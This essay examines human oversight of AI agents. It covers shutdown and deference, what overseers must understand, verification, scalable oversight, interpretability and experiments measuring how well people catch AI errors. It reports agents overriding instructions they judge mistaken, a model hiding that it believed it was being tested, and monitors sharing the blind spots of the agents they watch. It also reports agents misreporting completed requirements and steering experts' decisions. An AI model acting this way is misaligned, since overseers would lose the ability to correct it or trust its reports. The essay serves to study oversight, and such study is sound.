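The agent's stopping could be called cooperation, because it stops when its own calculation favours stopping. In the worked example, it obeys a human who errs 39% of the time and overrides one who errs 41% of the time, although both give the same instruction. Whether it obeys depends on its estimates, even when they are wrong. Carey therefore says that theorems about deference cannot replace a working shutdown button, which exists for cases where everything else has failed. He would rather depend on one small piece of verified code than on all of an agent's beliefs being right.

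People already use "control" for arrangements that depend on the willingness of those being controlled. A manager's instructions work only if the staff follow them, and agency law requires that a principal have the right to instruct a human agent, even though the agent could disobey. Developers can also design and test an AI agent's willingness to accept correction. If it works as reliably as a brake, it seems arbitrary to say that only the brake gives control. Soares and colleagues write that sufficiently capable systems may be very difficult for people to correct unless the systems cooperate, so control that depends on willingness may be the only kind available over them.

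The two answers are easier to tell apart when the agent is confident that the group leader is wrong. An agent from the off-switch game may carry on, so she has its cooperation only while it trusts her judgment. An agent that always ranks her instruction above its other goals would stop anyway, which is much closer to control, provided the training has worked. Even then, the provider chose that ranking, and the group leader may not be able to check it.

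At present, she can stop the agent from sending mail, whether or not it is willing, by changing the password to her account. But this also stops it from answering students at all. If she wants it to treat them better, she still needs it to follow Friday's instruction on Monday.

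## How much an overseer must understand

The research-group leader had to find out that her agent was turning students away before she could write Friday's instruction. She only had to sort a log by sender and count, which didn't require knowing how the agent's model works. But she couldn't learn from the count why the agent refused the students, or whether it would follow the new instruction on Monday.

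Gaube and colleagues say that an overseer can intervene only if she understands enough to recognise when to act and has the power to do so. The tracing condition for meaningful human control likewise requires somebody to understand what a system can do. Neither requirement specifies exactly what the overseer has to understand.

### Goal, output, process and limits

She might need to understand the agent's goal, which here includes knowing that students matter more to her than the press. She might need to understand its output, meaning what a reply says, who will receive it and what effects it will have. She might also need to understand its process, which is how it arrived at that reply, from the messages it read down to the arithmetic inside its model. Finally, she might need to understand its limits, which are the kinds of work it does badly, such as telling apart two people with the same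 surname.

| | Goal | Output | Process | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes | Yes, for every draft | Only if the draft doesn't show whether it is right | Helpful, to know which drafts to read slowly |
| Veto | Yes | Yes, before the time runs out | As for approval | Yes, if she can't read everything and has to choose |
| Repair | Yes | Yes, including its effects | Often, to find what else the error touched | Helpful, to prevent a repeat |
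| Advance constraint | Yes | No | Not if something outside the agent enforces the limit | Yes |

Repairing an agent's mistake can require more understanding than approving its actions. To stop a misdirected email, the group leader only has to notice the wrong address. If she finds the error in the evening, after the email has been sent, she also has to check whether the agent has stored the wrong address in its memory and used it in five other replies.

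An overseer can set some constraints in advance with very little understanding of the agent. If she knows that it sometimes leaks information, she can have the mail server reject attachments without knowing how the agent picks recipients. If she instead gives an instruction in plain language, she has to predict how the agent will interpret it.

Manheim and Homewood ask more of an overseer, who they think generally needs to understand a system's inputs and outputs, its design and components, how the parts interact, and how the whole responds to different kinds of change. This seems right for someone certifying a system for a whole company but excessive for someone stopping one email. A driver can read her speed from a speedometer, one of their own examples, even if she knows nothing about engines.

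### Whether control requires a model

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) makes the well-known argument that nobody can control a system well without a model of it.

In the theorem, a system can be in various states, a regulator responds to each state with an action, and the two together produce an outcome. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure variation by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same:

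H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. They proved that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always responds to the same state with the same action, so that a function h gives its action r for each state s:

r = h(s)

Suppose half of the group leader's mail is urgent, and the agent always answers it the same day. For the other half, the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to answer the same day or next week. Three quarters of her correspondents then get a same-day answer, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the agent answered everything the same day, the entropy would be 0. The coin toss can't be optimal, because the agent can always lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common.

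The general proof works the same way. In an optimal regulator, every action it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can then drop all but one without changing the outcome, which leaves one action per state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

That is a very loose sense of "model". A thermostat that turns the heater on below 20 degrees and off above it passes the test. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 blog post, says that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" its author had seen in mathematics. It points out that a regulator that merely copied the system's state as its action would also count as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator sees that state perfectly. Conant and Ashby noted that a regulator that is more complicated than necessary can be equally successful without being a model.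 Their measure of success is also odd for an overseer, since an agent that leaks every manuscript has an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are highly unlikely to hold in the real world.

The blog post repairs the theorem by changing the problem. Its regulator receives some information, keeps a summary of it, and later receives more information that determines which decision it must make. Suppose that the regulator must decide optimally while storing as little information as possible, and that the later decisions vary enough for any difference in its beliefs to matter. Then the summary must contain exactly the probabilities that the regulator should assign to the system's possible states, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model.

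The repaired version implies that an overseer needs a richer model of the agent when she has more ways to intervene and can't foresee which of them she will need. Suppose the group leader reads a long log on Friday and keeps a page of notes. If the only decision she could face on Monday is whether to switch the agent off, a one-word note is enough. If she may have to rewrite its instructions, warn a collaborator or find an old reply, her notes must describe far more fully what the agent has been doing.

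Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, offer another way to make the slogan true. They call something a good regulator if, from at least some starting conditions, it keeps things within acceptable limits indefinitely, as when a thermostat holds a room between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as its sensors respond. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the regulator, so an overseer who is a good regulator in this sense may still know almost nothing.

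None of these versions shows that the group leader must understand how her agent works inside to control it. Conant and Ashby's paper contains a better argument for understanding. When a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its blood gets warmer without cooling first, because nerves in the skin have already sensed the cold air. This is feedforward, like the outdoor sensor that turns up a heater, and Conant and Ashby considered it superior to waiting for an error.

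An overseer who knows that her agent mixes up people who share a surname can give it full email addresses before anything goes wrong. If she can only recognise a misdirected email, she has to wait for one to appear. Understanding the cause of an error lets her act earlier, which matters most when she can't undo the result.

### Detecting failures

Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the "sine qua non" of oversight, and say that understanding helps to provide it. An overseer can't correct a failure that nobody has noticed, but noticing one can take less understanding than they suggest. If the journalist who receives the manuscript calls to ask why it was sent, the group leader learns of the leak without understanding anything about the agent. She only has to understand her own goal well enough to see that the leak was a failure.

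Other failures are not obvious. A student who gets a polite refusal won't call to report that the agent has also refused seven others, because he doesn't know about them.

Failures can even make the record look better. Manheim and Homewood mention predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send officers. The officers record more crime in those places partly because they are there, and the new records then seem to confirm the prediction. Something similar could happen with the students. Suppose ten of them ask for meetings in one week and the agent refuses eight. Other students hear about this, and a month later only three ask and the agent refuses two. The record shows fewer refusals, though the students are worse off. The group leader has to understand how students react to being refused, which she can't learn by studying language models.

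In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make the stronger claim that approving AI-written work without comprehension is "meaningless". They focus on leading AI companies, where AI now writes most new code. They quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. They think the volume of work may overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces anything too difficult for an expert to understand.

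The proposed remedy resembles a thesis defence. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without help from AI. They can do this as a team, since each of them may understand only part of it. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can explain it, and repeated failures lead to wider suspensions.

The audit asks for different depths of understanding:

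| Required depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Thorough | The design, how the implementation behaves, and how the team produced it |
| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour |

In the last row, the auditors expect no more understanding than the industry as a whole has. So even this strict proposal does not require an overseer to know why a model does what it does. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that requires such a demonstration for frontier AI development to continue.

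### When checking is easier than producing

People can often check an answer they could not have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. They don't have to know how the person who found the numbers did it, or whether that person was honest.

Machine-checked proofs take this much further. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check each step against fixed rules. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

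At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read the longer proof and a little over five weeks to read the shorter one. People can know the theorem is true without reading either. Mathematicians may spend years working out why the argument works and what else they can do with it, but its correctness doesn't depend on their progress.

Someone still has to read the statement being proved. Lean can check that a formal statement follows from the rules, but not that it is the Riemann hypothesis. If someone had mistakenly restricted the statement to a region where the zeta function has no zeros, Lean would accept a short, valid proof of a worthless result. A specialist can rule this out by comparing the statement and its definitions with a textbook. This takes expertise, but the specialist has to read only a tiny part of the formal text.

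Of the four things an overseer might understand, this mathematician has to understand the goal exactly and can ignore how the AI reached its proof. She also has to trust the checker. This is easier than trusting the AI, because the part of Lean that accepts or rejects a proof is small, people have examined it for years, and it applies the same rules to everybody's proofs.

A person can meaningfully approve a proof they don't understand if an independent check exists and they understand what the check establishes. So Bodkin and colleagues are too sweeping if they mean that approval always requires understanding the work itself. But most of the code they worry about has no check this strong.

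*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) tries to bring programming closer to mathematics. It argues that reviewers who can no longer judge every change to a program can still judge the decisions and contracts against which a machine checks those changes. A contract is a precise statement of what a piece of software must do. Contracts are short, rarely revised and far fewer than the changes, so people have time to read them. The paper labels this argument as opinion. The approach's weak point is that a contract covers only what somebody thought to write down. A program could sort customer records as its contract requires and also send copies to a stranger.

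### Work without a checker

No program can check correspondence the way Lean checks a proof. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that human oversight has the most trouble keeping up when tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify. The paper is about legal responsibility for agents, but a refusal to a student is also that kind of task. The agent writes one in two seconds, and the group leader needs far longer to tell whether it was right.

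Parts of a reply do allow an independent check. Of the three errors her agent makes on a typical day, a program might catch two, by comparing the meeting in the wrong week with the dates in the earlier messages and the manuscript with a list of published papers. For the brusque refusal, she could ask a second language model whether the tone is acceptable, but its opinion would be much weaker than a certificate.

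Policy advice is even harder to check. Suppose a city council asks an agent whether it should charge drivers to enter the centre. An official can check that the sums are right, that the cited studies exist and that they found what the agent reports. But nobody can check a five-year traffic forecast until the five years are over, and by then the council will already have made its decision. Even then, it won't know how much traffic there would have been without the charge.

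Part of the question is how much the shopkeepers' losses should count against cleaner air for residents with asthma. The council has to decide this, and there is no hidden answer to check its decision against. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* argues that even if an agent could foresee the results of a choice more accurately than every engineer on a project, the choice would still belong to the project's owners, because they have to answer for what it trades off. This argument applies well beyond software. Councillors can rely on an agent more easily for the forecast than for the choice between shopkeepers and residents.

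### Using AI to help people judge AI

Where no checker exists, people may be able to get help from other AI systems. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions of it. Amodei and others (2016) described it as using limited amounts of human oversight effectively in training, and Bowman and others (2022) as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The group leader already has the problem in the 2016 definition, because she could easily judge any one of the 320 replies but doesn't have time to judge them all.

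In one approach, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human decides who is right. Proponents hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. If one system tells the council that the charge will halve traffic, its opponent can point out that the forecast assumes a new, unfunded tram line. The councillors then only have to check whether the tram line is funded, rather than rebuild the forecast.

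Other approaches rely less on a human judge. In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and test whether it does the task better than the weaker model. In constitutional AI, a model gives feedback according to written principles, so people don't have to judge each answer.

Researchers usually test these ideas by using a weak model in place of the human. *The Oversight Game* cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which weak language models judged stronger ones. The judging worked in some conditions but failed when the gap in ability became too large.

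Engels, Baek and colleagues quantified the decline in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models of different abilities play games in which one side oversees the other, and fitted curves to the results. They then calculated how well oversight would work as a chain, in which people trust one model to oversee a stronger one, then trust the stronger one to oversee an even stronger one. They set the total gap in ability at 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, a gap at which the stronger side can expect to win about ten contests in eleven.

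| Overseer's task | Calculated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Judge a debate | 51.7% |
| Find the traitor in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Find a hidden flaw in computer code | 10.0% |
| Win a simulated war | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger systems. They are calculated from games between models, so they don't predict how often a human official would be misled. Still, the best result is only slightly better than a coin toss, and the large difference between tasks suggests that success with debate may not carry over to reviewing code.

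Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. But a less formal practice is already in use. They quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the model GPT-6 Astra to read the first copy's output.

A monitor that resembles the agent may share its blind spots. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and a monitor catches 90% of those it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, it misses 10. If neither the monitor nor the agent can recognise 40 of the errors, the monitor catches 54 of the other 60 and misses 46 in total. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes the general point that monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor.

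### Looking inside the model

If the output can't show whether an agent has reasoned well, an overseer might look at the process instead. The easiest way is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

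Interpretability researchers study the activity inside the model directly. Lindsey's team at Anthropic had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

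Translating internal activity into ordinary language has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the second estimates the numbers from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the estimates match the original numbers, so the description has to carry information about them.

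During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An overseer who read only its answers would have missed this and might have trusted its good behaviour too much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the method's training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can recover the numbers, but doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable to people. They therefore confirmed their audit findings by other means.

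Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. It says that researchers poorly understand the limits of many techniques, and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

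Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in their neurons, the small units that make them up. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain mysterious. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons.

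He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. His company also has a commercial interest in the answer. Even if he is right, knowing each neuron's job would not by itself explain a decision, just as someone who knew the job of every employee in a bank would still have trouble predicting which loans it will refuse.

The group leader may eventually get a tool that produces explanations such as "the agent treats short notice as a sign that a request is unimportant". She could then learn in a minute what she now has to infer from a week of refusals, though such explanations may or may not help reviewers make better decisions. For now she should also count the refusals, because the count is accurate even if the explanation is wrong.

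### Needing less understanding

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. It calls the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". An overseer can narrow this gap by learning more or by arranging the work so that she needs to know less. The two best ways to reduce what she needs to know are to make actions reversible and to find a check that doesn't depend on the agent.

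| | An independent check exists | No independent check exists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | She needs to know her goal and roughly what the check covers, as with a booking that a program compares with her calendar. | She needs to judge a sample of outputs and learn the agent's limits from them, as with the tone of routine replies. |
| Hard to reverse | She needs to know exactly what the check establishes and what it misses, as with a filter for unpublished papers. | She needs to judge the output herself before it takes effect, and enough of the process to know what it left out. |

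In every case in this table, the overseer needs to understand the goal but not the model's arithmetic. A reliable way to read that arithmetic would help her most when an action is hard to reverse and can't be checked any other way.

Being able to reverse an error helps only if somebody notices it in time. After a wrong refusal, the group leader can offer the student another meeting, but only if she finds out about the mistake, and a polite refusal is easy to miss. An error that she could undo but wouldn't notice therefore belongs in the bottom row with the errors she can't undo.

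The division between the columns can also change. If she keeps a current list of published papers, a program can check attachments she previously had to judge herself. The list won't help with a student who needs advice before a Wednesday deadline. She can't check that request independently or correct a mistake afterward, so she has to read and understand it or leave the agent out of the decision.

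## Experiments with people overseeing AI

Nobody knows what share of her agent's errors the research-group leader would catch. Researchers can measure this for other people by planting errors in an AI system's work, letting those people correct the work, and counting how many of the errors they fix. The results are mostly discouraging, although overseers do much better under some conditions than others.

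*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry behind these experiments to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge pointed out that when a machine takes over routine work, the person supervising it loses the practice needed to step in when it fails. Later researchers found that people watch a reliable machine less closely and accept its output too readily (automation bias). *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

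Bainbridge wrote about operators who watched instruments and alarms. An agent's overseer instead gets a finished email or program, which can look right even when it is wrong. Overseers also have far more to check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Bainbridge's operators lost their skills, whereas a beginner with a coding agent can hand in a program she never had the skill to write or check.

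### Defects that pass the checks

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each produce six short Python functions with a coding agent. Participants had to get each function through an automatic check before handing it over, and the researchers warned them that the check covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the check. In the remaining two, it failed visibly, and a comment explained what was wrong.

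Participants repaired 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results and handed in code that still contained the other 43. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, their average confidence was nearly the same whether they had repaired the silent defect (4.30) or not (4.12).

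Most of them had made an effort. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check. The researchers traced how far each case got:

| Stage | Cases | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The code had a silent defect | 71 | |
| The participant checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 | 56% |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
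| The participant repaired it | 26 | 87% |

Participants repaired the other two defects in ways that don't fit this sequence.

One function had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. Participants failed far more often at choosing what to check than at any later step, each of which succeeded almost nine times in ten. Telling overseers to be more careful may therefore achieve little if they keep checking the wrong thing.

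Participants who knew Python better repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though these percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The overall rate of 39% depends on which defects were used, since the rate ranged from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the refunds.

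### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues separate three things that people often call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully someone thinks they have checked the work. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see the person do, such as reading the code, running tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is finding the defect and fixing it.

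A participant who ran the supplied example, asked the agent whether its code was correct and then gave a confidence rating of 5 would have the first two but not the last. The group leader could end up in the same position with her correspondence if she opened every draft, scrolled to the end and felt that she had done her job.

It is hard for an employer to tell whether an overseer is any good. In the experiment, how much people typed or moved the mouse did not distinguish the defects they caught from those they missed. They spent more of their time not typing when they caught a defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs either. Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they recognised a defect and 5.8 when they missed it, but some of the difference is probably time spent repairing the defects they found.

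People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. But the ratings were useful only for comparisons within the same person, since people who generally rated themselves higher than others did were not necessarily more thorough.

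### When a reliable system gets worse

An overseer may also have to notice that a whole system has stopped working properly. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had set its recommendations by hand to be right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and never in the last ten. As an extra clue in the last ten, the picture of each heartbeat came from a different recording.

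The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Whether this counts as successful oversight depends on whether the physicians are compared with the AI alone or with physicians working without it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the human and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the human alone. In the first block, the physicians would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation, so their involvement made the results worse. In later blocks they did better than the AI. Even in the last block, where all of its recommendations were wrong, they rejected more than half, so they had some power to correct it. But they did worse in these later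 blocks than physicians did before seeing the AI's advice, so patients would have been better off if the physicians had never seen it.

Tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the results, even though the blocks always came in the same order, because the physicians' unaided judgments did not get significantly worse. The mismatched pictures are a bigger problem for interpreting the last block, because they may have confused the physicians as well as warned them. The physicians also had no patient to examine and no other medical information. The data are from 2023 and 2024, but their age matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves.

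### Judging first

A common proposal for reducing automation bias, called cognitive forcing, is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Schlicker and colleagues had half of their physicians work this way, and it did not help. In the last block, these physicians scored 52% after seeing the advice, while those who had seen the advice first scored 65%.

So some physicians must have given up correct answers. Over the experiment they lost confidence in their first judgments, although these were about as accurate as before. This confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues think the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have led the physicians to doubt themselves rather than the system.

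That would have been sensible if the figure had still been true. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right in 86% of cases, so she should usually defer to it. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, it is right in only 20% of their disagreements, and she should usually keep her own answer. She can't tell which situation she is in by thinking harder about one heartbeat, so she needs up-to-date information about the system's reliability. Schlicker and colleagues point out that a hospital or developer can track reliability across many patients much more easily than a busy physician can.

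Looking things up may not protect people either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which participants knew that an AI model was usually but not always right, and found no overall advantage for the simple oversight methods they tested. According to *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the published version of this work, participants in the main experiment became more confident in the system's answers after researching online, even when those answers were wrong.

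Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study that had seemed to show a benefit from human oversight. They think participants probably answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This stops helping when the model's only errors are on questions the person can't answer. Suppose a person knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions. A weak model gets 60 right, with its 40 errors spread evenly across the questions, so she corrects 20 of them and together they score 80. A stronger model gets 95 right, and its five errors are all on questions she can't answer, so together they score 95, the same as the model alone.

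### Choices with two good answers

Many of an agent's decisions have no single right answer. In Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 specialists in inferring causes from data used an AI coding agent to analyse a policy, then recommended whether to continue it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) identifies the agent as Claude Code. Four choices during the analysis, and the final recommendation, each had two defensible options. For each, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The participants did not know about the coin toss.

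On the four analytical choices, participants followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference also shifted how often they abandoned a side they had already taken, by 53 percentage points. Its effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance. But the coin tosses still seem to have influenced the recommendations indirectly. In an unplanned analysis, the agent's leanings alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

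More than half of the participants considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Every option was defensible, so this isn't a failure to catch errors. Someone persuaded by a colleague has still made her own decision, and Herdagdelen and colleagues can't say whether their participants were persuaded or merely went along. However, the participants would mostly have chosen the opposite if the coin had landed the other way. Suppose the group leader's agent recommends giving the last free hour of the week to a funder and offers three good reasons. She may approve, remember the decision as hers, and never find out that she would have approved an equally good case for the student. Although an approval gate gives her the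 final say over each hour, the agent's leaning could still determine how she divides her time over a year.

### Displays of what the agent did

Designers often try to help overseers by showing them the agent's steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of such displays, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and records its actions in text and screenshots.

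In the opening study, participants ran several tasks at once with the standard display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. In another task, the agent's log recorded three items in a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed the log.

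The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a brief explanation with links to evidence, and a list of the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart (39%), 12 of 23 with the explanation (52%) and 15 of 23 with the list (65%). They took nearly nine minutes per task with the list, compared with six and a half with the other displays. Each display was used for different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

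People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page.

For the last study, the researchers linked the list to the full log and compared this display with the ordinary log, using 12 new participants. They reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

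| Measure | Ordinary log | New display | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer as wrong | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Time for all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

With so few participants, the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on error-finding time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the display may not have helped people find errors faster at all. The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

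The gain in accuracy is also less useful than it looks. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the new display or the log. They were slightly more accurate with the new display only because they rejected no correct answers, compared with two when they used the log.

The new display may have made people overconfident because it put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. If so, it made the agent's account easier to follow but no easier to check. Listing the agent's assumptions seems more promising. If the group leader's agent listed "short-notice requests are unimportant" as an assumption, she could object before it refused any students, instead of having to work out the pattern from a week of replies. Several participants thought the assumptions would be more useful in daily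 life than in the study, where each question had one official answer.

### Short sessions and frequent errors

Researchers who have an hour with each participant need errors to be common. The agent's code was defective in two thirds of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, and the heart-sound system was wrong on 20 of its 40 recordings. If the group leader's agent gets 1% of its replies wrong, the errors she is looking for are much rarer. To observe 71 silent defects at that rate, researchers would need about 7,100 tasks. At six minutes each, that is 710 hours, or about 20 hours for each of 36 participants.

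People probably watch less closely when errors are so rare, in which case laboratory figures overstate how well they oversee agents. Today's models also make fewer obvious mistakes than those in some of these studies, and the remaining mistakes are presumably harder to spot. On the other hand, participants had little reason to care about an invented billing system, whereas the group leader knows her students and will have to apologise to them. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues about putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. Experiments this short can't show which of these effects is larger, or how well anyone oversees an agent after several months.

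These experiments also provide very little evidence about after-the-fact correction. Participants judged code, diagnoses and answers before anything depended on them, and nobody had to recover a payment or contact a patient. The experiments therefore mostly measure how well people would use a gate or a veto.

### Where people did better

Supervision looked more effective in an experiment on manipulative websites. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, gave 22 people 16 tasks on sites with deceptive designs, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, doing the other eight. They could pause the recording, let it continue as a sign of approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

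| Deceptive design | Avoided it alone | Avoided it when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure or communication | 25% | 50% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

Avoidance rose for ten of the 16 designs, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14, which its own figures don't support. Only about ten people saw each design in each condition. Some of the result is also due to Operator, which Tang and colleagues chose because it had resisted these designs better than five other agents.

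Participants often succeeded by stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This protected them from tricks they had not recognised. Stopping the agent had no downside in this experiment, unlike in the group leader's correspondence.

The participants also saw less of the websites when supervising the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone, because they concentrated on whatever the agent had selected. One said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." But when the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, they almost always examined what it was about to do. This suggests that confirmation requests may work when they are rare, but it doesn't show what the same people would do with 320 requests a day.

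Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study also readily identified faulty code when the automatic check failed, and they could not move on until the code passed. The effect on later work was weaker. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. People may become alert after a failure and relax after the next success, but those 11 cases came from only six people, and two more repairs would have tripled the rate.

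Showing people their own mistakes may have had a more lasting effect. After three tasks, the researchers told participants how well their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they repaired rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better, but they did not check more often, and their confidence hardly changed. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

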